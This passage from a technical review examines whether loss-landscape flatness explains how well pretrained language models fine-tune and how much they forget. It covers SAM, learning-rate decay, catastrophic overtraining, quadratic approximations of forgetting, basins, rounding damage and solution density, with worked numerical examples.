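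Yano and colleagues also didn't compare models at equal pretraining loss. An earlier checkpoint from a run with decay might have the same loss as the constant-rate model and fine-tune just as well. Watts and colleagues ruled out this explanation for SAM, but not for constant-rate training.

A higher peak learning rate lets the weights move further, and it can change their size and the features the network learns. SAM changes the gradient at every step, and Wen and colleagues found that it can produce good models for reasons other than flatness. Still, three recipes that work in different ways all improved the frontier, and all three should lower curvature. Together they make flatness a more likely explanation than any one of them would alone. They are weaker evidence than three independent tests, because raising the peak rate and shortening the decay both reduce the time the model spends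 at very low learning rates.

### Other optimisers, larger models and reinforcement learning

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the SAM experiments, compares pretraining with two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, without aiming for flatness. The group pretrained nearly 600 models, with 30 million to 600 million weights, and compared their learning–forgetting frontiers. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. It was also better after fine-tuning if pretraining had been short, but with enough pretraining data AdamW overtook it. On StackMathQA, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest.

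When Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights, the loss rose more for the Muon models at every amount of pretraining data they tested, and the difference grew with the amount of data. At small budgets the Muon models still had the better frontier because they started from a lower loss. Robustness seems to decide the comparison only when the difference in robustness is large relative to the difference in pretraining loss. Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how much higher the model scores the correct word than other words, not to curvature.

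How these effects change with model size is uncertain. At 800 tokens per weight, Watts and colleagues found that SAM had a larger advantage in models with 60 million and 150 million weights than in models with 20 million. In Yano and colleagues' experiments, the constant schedule's lead was larger with 8 billion weights than with 1 billion, but this compares only two sizes. Today's leading models are far larger than any of these.

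Both groups fine-tuned on written examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. Watts and colleagues leave open how the flatness of a pretrained model affects these methods or adapters, which train a small number of added weights. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies sharpness-aware training during reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. Reinforcement learning may move the weights by different distances and in different directions than fine-tuning on examples does, so the benefit of pretraining for flatness could be quite different in size.

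## Does curvature account for what fine-tuning makes a model forget?

According to the second-order account, SAM and higher pretraining learning rates reduce forgetting by lowering the curvature of the pretraining loss along the path that fine-tuning takes. A direct test is to compare the quadratic prediction of each fine-tuned model's pretraining loss with the measured loss. This test is of interest largely because of a puzzling finding that some models end up worse after fine-tuning if they were pretrained for longer.

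### Better base models, worse fine-tuned models

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues took six checkpoints from the pretraining run of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of instructions and responses. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a test of school science. It did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

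The scores are averages over three fine-tuning runs, and each checkpoint used the learning rate that scored best on AlpacaEval, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the lower score on that test. The choice of rate could explain some of the loss on ARC, because the best rate for AlpacaEval may cause a lot of forgetting. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

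The OLMo-1B checkpoints also differ in their learning rate, which fell during the run. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, each time lowering the rate from the same peak to zero. They added Gaussian noise, scaled to the size of each layer's weights at initialisation so that it was equally strong for every token budget. The more pretraining a model had, the more the noise raised its perplexity. As the token budget grew, the base model at first improved faster than its sensitivity to noise increased, so the noisy model improved too. Beyond some budget the noisy model got worse, and with stronger noise this happened at a smaller budget.

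Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on the amount of pretraining. The extra forgetting must therefore come from the shape of the landscape in the direction the weights moved, as the curvature account requires. If the landscape is quadratic and its curvature quadruples, halving the fine-tuning rate should keep forgetting constant, but the model may learn less of the task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each task, long pretraining still eventually raised perplexity on general text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and perplexity on the task itself for two.

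### A linear network that forgets more as it learns more

Springer and colleagues reproduce part of this behaviour in a two-layer linear network that learns a linear map with d inputs and d outputs. It learns the map's singular values, which they call features, roughly one at a time from largest to smallest. Learning a feature of size s lowers the loss by s². But if we add noise with variance γ² to every weight, the feature also raises the expected loss by 2dγ²s, because each layer multiplies the noise in the other.

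With ten inputs and noise of standard deviation 0.2, learning a feature of size s adds 0.8s to the loss through the noise. A feature of size 3 lowers the loss by 9 and the noise adds 2.4, so the noisy network improves. A feature of size 0.5 lowers the loss by only 0.25 and the noise adds 0.4, so the noisy network gets worse even though the network without noise improves. The trace of the Hessian here is 4d times the sum of the learned features' sizes, so it rises with every feature learned, without any learning-rate decay.

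For fine-tuning, the theory assumes a new task with the same singular directions but different feature sizes. Fine-tuning can change only the features that the network has learned. Suppose a feature has size 0.5 in pretraining and 2 in the new task. If the network has learned it, fine-tuning changes its size to 2, and the feature then adds (2 − 0.5)², or 2.25, to the pretraining loss. If the network hasn't learned it, the feature stays at zero and adds only 0.5², or 0.25.

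Some of the extra forgetting in this model comes from how far the weights move, since a network with more features moves in more directions during fine-tuning. The theory also doesn't reproduce OLMo-1B's lower AlpacaEval score, because without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, each extra feature lets the linear network fit the new task better.

### Why a sharper model behaves like one with a higher learning rate

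Rofin and colleagues tested whether the learning rate used in fine-tuning affects forgetting even when the model learns the same amount. They fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights each on Anthropic-HH at several constant learning rates and measured general ability on six tasks. At equal training loss on Anthropic-HH, the models fine-tuned at higher rates had forgotten more. Their internal representations had also rotated further from those of the base model, measured by the average angle between the main directions of the two sets of activations.

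Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight changes can't explain the extra forgetting at higher learning rates, because all the runs reached the same loss. But two runs can reach the same loss after their weights have moved different distances. A higher rate could cause more forgetting because it moves the weights further, and ruling this out requires measuring how far they moved.

They do give a plausible reason why higher learning rates would be less efficient. Along individual steps early in fine-tuning, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step length, while the loss followed a convex curve. If a step of length α lowers the loss by α − ½kα², where k is the curvature, and rotates the representations in proportion to α, then the loss reduction per unit of rotation is proportional to 1 − ½kα, which falls as α grows.

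| Step length | Curvature | Fall in loss | Rotation per unit of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.12 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.06 | 1.67 |

Doubling the step length has the same effect on the last column as doubling the curvature, because the column depends only on their product. Rofin and colleagues saw this pattern in OLMo-1B. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, later and sharper checkpoints were more likely to overshoot the point of lowest loss along a step, and their representations rotated faster.

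This argument uses the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, whereas the quadratic term for forgetting uses the curvature of the pretraining loss. Rofin and colleagues measured sharpness on pretraining text and assumed that it carries over to the fine-tuning loss. Later checkpoints also differ from earlier ones in what they have learned, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness.

### Tokens or learning-rate decay?

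Springer and colleagues attribute overtraining to longer pretraining, but Rofin and colleagues attribute it to learning-rate decay "rather than token budget alone". Their best evidence again comes from SmolLM3, which was pretrained at a constant learning rate for a long period. They fine-tuned checkpoints from across the run for the same number of steps. The rotation of the representations stayed level until the pretraining learning rate began to fall, then rose sharply. At high fine-tuning learning rates, forgetting jumped at the same point.

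Part of that jump could arise because they measure forgetting as the difference between a checkpoint's scores before and after fine-tuning. Learning-rate decay usually improves the base model. If it raises the base score by two points and fine-tuning wipes out the gain, measured forgetting rises by two points even though the fine-tuned model is no worse than it would have been without decay. This doesn't explain the rotation, but the change in training data that often comes with decay might.

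Springer and colleagues' small models don't settle the question either. All of them ended at a learning rate of zero, so a difference in the final rate can't explain the results. But with a cosine schedule, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for nearly a fifth of the run, so a model trained on 128 billion tokens takes 32 times as many steps at these low rates as one trained on 4 billion. If a low rate allows sharper solutions and reaching them takes time, both the number of training tokens and the learning rate decay matter.

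In the SAM experiments of Watts and colleagues, sensitivity also grew with the token budget, but so did the difference in training setup: for models with 60 million weights, they used a peak learning rate of 0.001 for the smaller budgets and 0.0003 for the largest. A lower peak should by itself permit more sharpness. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that the landscape is extremely sharp early in pretraining and then gradually widens, so sharpness doesn't simply accumulate with tokens.

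One could separate the two causes by training at a constant learning rate, saving checkpoints at different token counts, and giving each the same short decay. If the later checkpoints still forgot more, decay couldn't be the whole explanation. Comparing each checkpoint with and without the decay would show how much decay adds to the forgetting.

### Comparing the prediction with the measured loss

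Watts and colleagues tested the quadratic approximation on models with 60 million weights fine-tuned on StarCoder. For each run, they calculated the quadratic term for forgetting, ½δᵀHδ, using the actual change in the weights, δ. They then added this term to the original pretraining loss and compared the total with the measured loss.

The prediction was usually too high. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and became less accurate as the rate rose. It was also less accurate after longer pretraining, and less accurate for models pretrained with AdamW than for those pretrained with SAM. Among the AdamW models trained on 192 billion tokens, it was most accurate for those with the highest peak pretraining learning rates.

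The formula leaves out the slope of the pretraining loss at the start of the move and any change in curvature along the way. If its prediction is too high, the loss initially slopes downhill, the curvature falls with distance, or both. For example, if the loss rises by 2r² − r³ at distance r, the quadratic prediction of 2r² is 5 per cent too high at a distance of 0.1 and 33 per cent too high at 0.5.

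Watts and colleagues treat the quadratic term as an empirical upper bound on forgetting, but lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. Suppose the predicted rise in loss is 1.0 for model A and 0.5 for model B, while the measured rises are 0.3 and 0.4. Both predictions are valid upper bounds, but B forgets more even though its bound is half as large. We could infer that B forgets less only if its bound were below A's measured rise of 0.3.

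The approximation is also least accurate for AdamW models after long pretraining, where SAM's advantage is greatest. Because it overestimates forgetting more for AdamW models than for SAM models, the difference in predicted forgetting may exaggerate SAM's benefit. The prediction is close at low fine-tuning rates, so curvature accounts for most of the forgetting there, at least for these small models and this task.

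The upper bound does not hold everywhere either. Springer and colleagues made a similar comparison for models with 30 million weights, along the line from the pretrained weights to a model fine-tuned on AG News, a news classification dataset. The quadratic prediction was accurate close to the pretrained weights, but further away the true loss was substantially higher than predicted, as it was for strong Gaussian noise. The curvature must therefore increase somewhere along the line in their models, whereas it probably decreases in those of Watts and colleagues.

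The two studies differ in their models, pretraining text and fine-tuning tasks, and it isn't clear which difference matters. In both, the curvature at the pretrained weights predicts the effect of small weight changes well and of large ones poorly. Whether the prediction is too high or too low seems to depend on the setting.

### The direction of fine-tuning depends on the model

Watts and colleagues also measured directional sharpness along the moves, using the same fine-tuning learning rate for all the models. Sharpness rose with the amount of pretraining, but it rose more slowly with SAM than with AdamW and was always lower. At the largest token budget, it fell steadily as the peak pretraining learning rate increased. They conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by making the landscape flatter along the move, not by making the move shorter.

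The sharpness measurements alone don't establish the second half of this conclusion, about distance. It is plausible, because Springer and colleagues found that the distance depends mainly on the fine-tuning rate. But SAM's large advantage on StarCoder was at equal fine-tuning loss, and models fine-tuned at the same rate don't necessarily reach the same loss. Measuring the distances at equal loss would settle the question.

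A further difficulty, which Watts and colleagues acknowledge, is that two pretrained models may move in different directions when fine-tuned on the same data. Lower directional sharpness can therefore mean either that the landscape is flatter or that fine-tuning moves the weights in a less curved direction. In the two-weight bowl, with curvatures 4 and 0.1, a diagonal move has a directional sharpness of 2.05, while a move 10 degrees away from the shallow direction has 0.22, about a ninth as much.

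The noise in the noise tests doesn't depend on what the model has learned, and SAM models were less sensitive to it too, so SAM probably makes the landscape flatter on average. It is unknown how much SAM also changes the path the weights take during fine-tuning. To investigate this, one could measure each model's curvature along the other model's fine-tuning direction. This would make most sense for the two versions of OLMo-2-1B, which came from the same checkpoint, because individual weights in separately trained networks may not have matching roles.

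Watts and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which aims to reduce forgetting during fine-tuning by penalising the squared change in each weight, multiplied by an estimate of that weight's importance for the pretraining text. This penalty is a simplified version of the quadratic term that treats every weight separately. When they applied it to both kinds of model, those pretrained with SAM still had the better learning–forgetting frontier. It therefore seems unlikely that SAM's advantage comes entirely from smaller changes to important individual weights, although the penalty misses steep directions that combine many weights.

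### How far does the basin extend?

A quadratic bowl gets steadily steeper with distance from its centre, but a real basin may have a nearly flat floor and steep walls. The curvature at the centre is then a poor guide to where the walls begin. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) similarly define a basin as a convex region where the loss is nearly constant, with higher loss just outside it.

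In one experiment, researchers pretrained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned them on other kinds of images. They then averaged the weights of pairs of trained networks in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the two. Performance did not drop along this line when both networks started from the same pretrained weights. It dropped clearly between networks trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights.

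| Images | Distance between two fine-tuned networks | Distance from pretrained to fine-tuned | Distance between two trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |

The distances also show that fine-tuning doesn't move in a random direction. For clip art, the networks ended 178 apart. If each moved a distance of 157, their moves had a cosine similarity of about 0.36. Two random moves of that length in so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular and would end about 222 apart.

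Neyshabur and colleagues measured performance on the new task, so their result concerns the solution fine-tuning reaches, not how much the network forgets. They also found that fine-tuning could start from an earlier pretraining checkpoint without losing accuracy, and suggest that this is possible once pretraining has entered its final basin. The later checkpoints weren't worse, so this isn't catastrophic overtraining, but it is an early sign that further pretraining need not improve the fine-tuned model.

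Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) present evidence on forgetting in language models in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. They describe a basin within which a model's benchmark scores hardly change and outside which it loses all its abilities. Pretraining creates a basin for basic abilities, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for specific abilities such as mathematics, coding or safety. Fine-tuning that stays within the larger basin should therefore preserve the basic abilities.

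The flat floor appears in benchmark scores because a score changes only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, while the likelihood of the right answers changes smoothly. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and the right one leads by 3 in the model's raw outputs, which gives a loss of 0.05. If a change in the weights cuts the lead to 1, the loss rises more than sixfold, to 0.31, but the model still answers correctly. At a lead of −0.5, the loss is 0.97 and the answer is wrong. A quadratic might fit the loss over this range reasonably well, but it couldn't fit the score, which stays constant and then drops.

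This difference may also help reconcile Chen, Dong and colleagues' finding that basins widen during pretraining with Springer and colleagues' finding that models become more sensitive to noise. If longer pretraining increases the lead of right answers over wrong ones, it could take more noise to change the score even though the same noise raises the loss more. The studies used different models and noise, so this is only one possible explanation. Basins also grew with model size, which fits the absence of overtraining in the larger OLMo models.

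A basin can be wide in random directions, but Chen, Dong and colleagues found it much narrower in the worst direction. The later version of their paper, *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026), proves that the size of the basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, even if an adversary chooses the direction.

A standard argument about Gaussian noise shows how such a guarantee can work, and why it may be weak. Let a model's average score be 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 when we add noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance d in any direction, the average score under the same noise is at least

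Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.61 when d equals σ and 0.24 when d is twice σ. But d is the length of the whole move, while σ is the noise in a single weight. In a model with a billion weights, the noise moves the weights a total distance of about 31,600σ, so tolerating it guarantees safety in every direction only over a tiny fraction of that distance.

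The 3-billion-weight models in the Nexus experiments moved a distance of 3.3 to 4.5 when trained on benchmark tasks. This argument guarantees little after such a move unless the models can tolerate noise with a standard deviation of several units in every weight, and most weights in a language model are far smaller than 1. Ordinary fine-tuning does much less damage than an adversary could, but a wide basin in random directions isn't enough to prove this.

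## When does flatness fail to predict transfer, and what else could explain it?

Pretraining with SAM usually reduced forgetting, although it didn't help the largest model on MusicPile. The evidence for flatness is much weaker in experiments on image and language classifiers. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues compared sharpness with test error across several hundred networks. In most groups the flatter networks did no better, and in some they did worse.

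### Sharpness across hundreds of classifiers

Their main measure was adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change by up to a small fraction of its size (0.2 per cent for the ImageNet models). They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, and summarised each comparison with Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher test error, −1 if it always has the lower, and 0 if the two happen equally often. If flatness helps, the correlation should be clearly positive.

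| Networks | What differed in training | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Regularisation, image augmentation, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP, fine-tuned 71 times on ImageNet | Learning rate, length, augmentation and others | No clear relation on ImageNet, negative on three sets of unusual images |
| BERT, fine-tuned 50 times on MNLI | Random seed | At most 0.04 |
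| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | 0.30 or −0.36 |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | As low as −0.68 |

CLIP is an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, and MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The two figures for ResNets, a type of image classifier, come from measuring sharpness with and without normalising the network's outputs. A correlation of 0.04 means the sharper network had the higher error in 52 per cent of pairs, and −0.68 means it did in only 16 per cent.

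All these measurements describe the landscape after training or fine-tuning, whereas the pretraining studies measure it before fine-tuning. The 71 CLIP models all started from the same pretrained weights, and so did the 50 BERT models, so the flatness of those weights can't explain the differences within either group. The BERT models differed only in random seed, yet their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 per cent on one category of HANS, a set of sentences that tests whether models rely on superficial cues. Such variation limits how much any property of the pretrained weights can predict.

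The CLIP result is compatible with the second-order account. Higher fine-tuning learning rates led to flatter endpoints, but they also changed CLIP's original features more, and those features had worked well on unusual images. In the expansion for forgetting, a higher rate increases the distance from the pretrained weights. It can also lower the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, but that curvature doesn't appear in the expansion, so a flat endpoint can occur with more forgetting.

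The learning rate also accounts for much of the link between flatness and test error on CIFAR-10. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, the flatter ones had lower test error, and they had mostly trained at higher learning rates. The relation did not hold when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks trained with different augmentation. Sharpness may therefore have predicted test error among networks with the same augmentation only because it correlated with the learning rate. Pretraining studies that vary the learning rate and then correlate sharpness with results may have the same problem.

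Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a small example in which no single measure of flatness could work for all data. The network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. After a correction for rescaling, its average sharpness is the sum of the |βᵢ|, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. With coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both are 1. With (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the average sharpness is 1.6 and the worst-case sharpness is 0.4. The first network is therefore flatter by the average measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The first is likely to predict better if only one input matters, and the second if all four do. They trained 200 such networks on a problem where 90 per cent of the true coefficients were zero. The average measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss, but the worst-case measure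 could rank the networks in the opposite order.

### A network that is as flat as possible and has only memorised

Even the very flattest networks don't always do well. Wen and colleagues found two-layer ReLU networks that are counterexamples, and one is easy to construct by hand. Sharpness can therefore be a poor guide at the flat extreme as well as among the other networks.

Each input is a string of 15 signs, +1 or −1, and its target is +1 or −1. A hidden unit computes w·x + b, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by a. A unit can memorise a string s with w = 2s and b = −28. For s, w·x is 30, so the unit's activation is 2, and setting a to ½ or −½ gives the right output. Any other string differs from s in at least one sign, so w·x is at most 26 and the unit outputs zero. With one such unit for each training example, the network fits all its training data and outputs zero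 for every other string.

With a squared-error loss, we can calculate the trace as in Liu and colleagues' proof about brackets, which gives 2² for the outgoing weight plus 16 × (½)² for the incoming weights and the bias, or 8 in total. No network of this form can fit the data with a lower trace, because each active unit adds at least 2 × √16 = 8 times the size of its contribution to the output, and the sizes of these contributions must add up to at least 1. The network that has learned nothing general is therefore among the flattest of this form that fit the data. It needs the bias because without one each unit would respond to about half of all strings.

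The expansion for transfer handles this case correctly and shows how little flatness and closeness can guarantee. Take the unseen strings as the downstream task, with the loss defined as half the squared error. Every unit is off for these strings, so no small change to the weights alters the output, and the network is already at a minimiser of the downstream loss. The distance to the minimiser and the curvature are both zero, but the loss is still ½, all of which comes from the floor.

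Pretraining uses too much text for a model to memorise it one example at a time, so this failure is probably a bigger risk when fine-tuning on a small dataset. SAM and similar algorithms sometimes avoid such solutions even where they exist.

### Does rounding break flat models?

*When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample to the link between flatness and robustness. Armstrong rounded the weights of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million weights, to 4 bits at each of 154 checkpoints. From step 77,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, perplexity before rounding rose only from 33.4 to 35.3, while the increase due to rounding grew from 13 to 517 per cent. Rounding to 8 bits never raised perplexity by as much as 1 per cent. Armstrong argues that a model can be flat, with a top eigenvalue near zero, and still have much higher perplexity after 4-bit rounding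 because its weights have drifted to positions that fit the 4-bit grid poorly.

But he reports no measurement of curvature, and the rounding results suggest that it increased. In a quadratic landscape, the damage from rounding grows with the square of the grid spacing. If both grids covered the same range, the 4-bit spacing would be about 17 times as wide and the rise in loss about 290 times as large. The expected ratio is somewhat lower here, because the 8-bit grid had to cover a whole row of weights and the 4-bit grid only 128 at a time. Converting the increases in perplexity to increases in loss gives these figures:

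| Training step | Rise in loss, 4 bits | Rise in loss, 8 bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77,000 | 0.12 | 0.0011 | 109 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 | 0.0020 | 193 |
| 120,000 | 0.95 | 0.0056 | 170 |
| 143,000 | 1.82 | 0.0079 | 231 |

The ratios are about the size that a quadratic predicts. The damage from 8-bit rounding started very small but also grew sevenfold, so the model wasn't immune to it, as Armstrong believes. Rising curvature would explain both columns, but so would a wider range of weights, which spaces the rounding levels further apart in both grids. The learning rate fell to a fifth of its value over the same steps, which would have permitted higher sharpness. The collapse looks more like a model becoming sharp than a flat model failing, and it fits Watts and colleagues' finding that SAM reduces the damage from 4-bit rounding.

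One of Armstrong's experiments seems to conflict with the idea that higher learning rates ought to favour flatter regions and so reduce damage. He continued training from step 70,000 for 30,000 steps, and found that returning the learning rate to its maximum every 10,000 steps increased the final damage from 12.3 to 16.7 per cent. However, he took the last measurement at the end of the third cycle, just after the rate had decayed again. The continuations with and without these increases also both used about 8,000 tokens per step, compared with 2 million in the original run, and ended with a perplexity of about 44, so neither resembles normal pretraining.

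The rise in perplexity before rounding also means Armstrong's checkpoints weren't equally good to start with. A follow-up described in the forum discussion *Don't assume your final checkpoint is the best one to quantize* had the same problem on a different set of text.

### When the pretraining loss is enough

Flatness matters less if models with the same pretraining loss usually do equally well downstream. Chen and colleagues plotted average downstream loss against pretraining loss for checkpoints trained with AdamW and with Muon, and the two curves almost coincided. Muon's final pretraining loss was 0.029 lower than AdamW's and its average accuracy was 2.3 points higher, about as expected from the lower loss alone. They cite similar findings by Kaiyue Wen and others for optimisers related to Muon.

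Nexus was the exception in their plot. Even at a setting they rejected as too strong, its pretraining loss was 0.016 higher than AdamW's, but its average downstream loss was still 0.004 lower. So the single curve doesn't hold for all optimisers, though it seems to hold for two that developers actually use.

This is evidence against the flatness account only if Muon and AdamW reach solutions that differ in flatness, which is uncertain for these models. Li and colleagues found that noise damaged Muon's models more than AdamW's. If the same is true of Chen and colleagues' models, a difference in average curvature had no visible effect on the downstream loss before fine-tuning. The second-order expansion allows for this because it uses the curvature along a single line, not the average.

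The evidence is mixed on whether models that are stronger after pretraining remain stronger after fine-tuning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models trained to solve puzzles by giving a sequence of moves against an opponent. Among models of the same size, those stronger after pretraining were consistently stronger after fine-tuning, but they had mostly had more pretraining of the same kind. When the optimiser differs, the ranking can reverse, as it did for Muon and AdamW in Li and colleagues' experiments.

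### Margins and features

Li and colleagues tested their explanation of that reversal using a ratio, the margin by which the correct word outscores other words divided by a measure of spread. They compared this ratio with the amount of noise needed to raise the loss by 0.05 or 0.1. Across 72 checkpoints the rank correlation was 0.83, and it was higher among models trained with the same optimiser. In a simple linear memory for facts, it also took more noise to wipe out half of the facts when the ratio was larger.

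Margin and curvature are linked, so they aren't really competing explanations. If a model chooses between two words and gives the right one probability p, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin (the right word's logit minus the other's) is p(1 − p). This falls from 0.20 at a margin of 1 to 0.045 at a margin of 3. A larger margin therefore makes the loss flatter, unless the model achieves it in a way that makes the margin more sensitive to the weights. The ratio may explain why some models are flat.

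A more independent explanation, particularly for results from linear probes, is that SAM could improve features as a side effect. Suppose the right answer's logit is 4 higher than the wrong answer's on one training example and equal to it on another. Each example affects the weight update in proportion to the probability of a wrong answer, which is 0.018 for the first and 0.5 for the second, or 28 times as much. If SAM's uphill step lowers both logit differences by 1, these probabilities become 0.047 and 0.73, and the second example has only 15 times the effect of the first. The network therefore learns relatively more from examples it already gets right than it would without SAM, and may pick up further features from them. This would help transfer even if the curvature stayed the same.

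Weight decay could make a model easier to fine-tune while making it look sharper in raw units. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* links the better fine-tuning results to representations in which a linear classifier can separate the classes more easily. But weight decay also shrinks the weights, which raises the loss curvature with respect to any weights that feed into a normalisation layer. This effect doesn't always dominate. In Liu and colleagues' BookCorpus experiment, the model with weight decay and dropout was flatter than the one without either.

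*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a measure called RankMe to estimate how many dimensions a model's representations effectively use. It also fine-tunes successive checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, the data that Springer and colleagues used for OLMo-1B. With longer pretraining, RankMe rose and the loss on held-out Anthropic-HH examples kept falling, but the loss on a different set of instructions levelled off or rose slightly. The late checkpoints made about equally good chat models, with no clear drop like the one in OLMo-1B's AlpacaEval score. The two-layer linear network also predicts a trade-off between richer representations and robustness, because each feature it learns raises the trace, so features and curvature change together, at least in that model.

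### How many good solutions lie nearby?

Another explanation for easy fine-tuning is that large pretrained models have many good solutions near their weights. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) defines the solution density for a task as the probability that adding Gaussian noise to the weights improves the score by at least a given margin. Gan and Isola added noise of standard deviation 0.001 to every weight in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, and found that the density rose steadily with model size.

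They then turned this into a training method. It tries thousands of random changes to the weights, keeps the 50 models that do best on a small training set and combines their answers by vote. With equal training computation, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement-learning models that answered only once did not have the benefit of voting. Part of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

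Solution density depends on flatness, as an expansion of the downstream loss around the pretrained weights shows. Let h be the gradient of that loss and T the trace of its Hessian. Noise of standard deviation σ changes the loss by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖h‖, and the curvature adds about ½σ²T if it is spread over many directions. The probability that the loss falls by at least m is then roughly

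Φ(−(m + ½σ²T) / (σ‖h‖)),

with Φ as in the argument about basins. If σ‖h‖ and ½σ²T are both 0.02, noise lowers the loss in 16 per cent of cases. Halving the trace raises this to 31 per cent.

Flatness increases the density of helpful changes, but closeness to the task's minimiser can reduce it, because at the minimiser the gradient is zero and no small change helps. Gan and Isola saw this in small networks that predict the next value of a curve. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, some random changes made a network much better at continuing straight lines. After pretraining only on straight lines, the network was already nearly perfect and had nothing to gain. A high density therefore shows that a model has room for easy improvement, not that its downstream loss is already low before fine-tuning.

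The formula also suggests why the nearby solutions are specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks and found that the ones that helped most with one task tended to hurt others, especially in larger models. If the gradients of two tasks are nearly perpendicular, a random move that goes downhill on one is no more likely than any other random move to go downhill on the other, while curvature raises both losses.

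It is less clear that the formula can account for the size of the gains. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight moves the model only about 0.001 along any single direction, including the gradient's, so the loss hardly changes unless the gradient is very steep. Large gains in accuracy from such small moves may come from fixing answers that were already nearly right or nearly in the right format, and a smooth expansion of the loss describes such fixes poorly. The models also differed in size and pretraining loss, so these results can't explain differences between models with equal loss.

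### The last data before fine-tuning

Small differences in the data can also change how a model responds to later training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the amount used before that. After identical fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of one another on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The same preference training or reinforcement learning then produced very different results across the copies.

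One could describe this in second-order terms as equal losses with different landscapes around them, but the second-order account wouldn't have predicted it from the models' scores and doesn't explain why so little text should matter so much.

Checkpoints from a single run can differ almost as much. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA after training on mathematics, and one at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final one. Sharpness tends to rise late in pretraining, so the second-order account fits the lower score of the later checkpoint, but a gradual rise seems unlikely to cause a 6.5-point drop over 9 per cent more text. The researchers picked these two checkpoints because one did especially well and the other especially badly on a set of simpler tests, so most neighbouring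 checkpoints probably differ less.

These results make the evidence on learning-rate decay harder to interpret, because the training data often changes during decay too. Lu and colleagues' experiment suggests that this change in data could affect later training even if the landscape did not become sharper.
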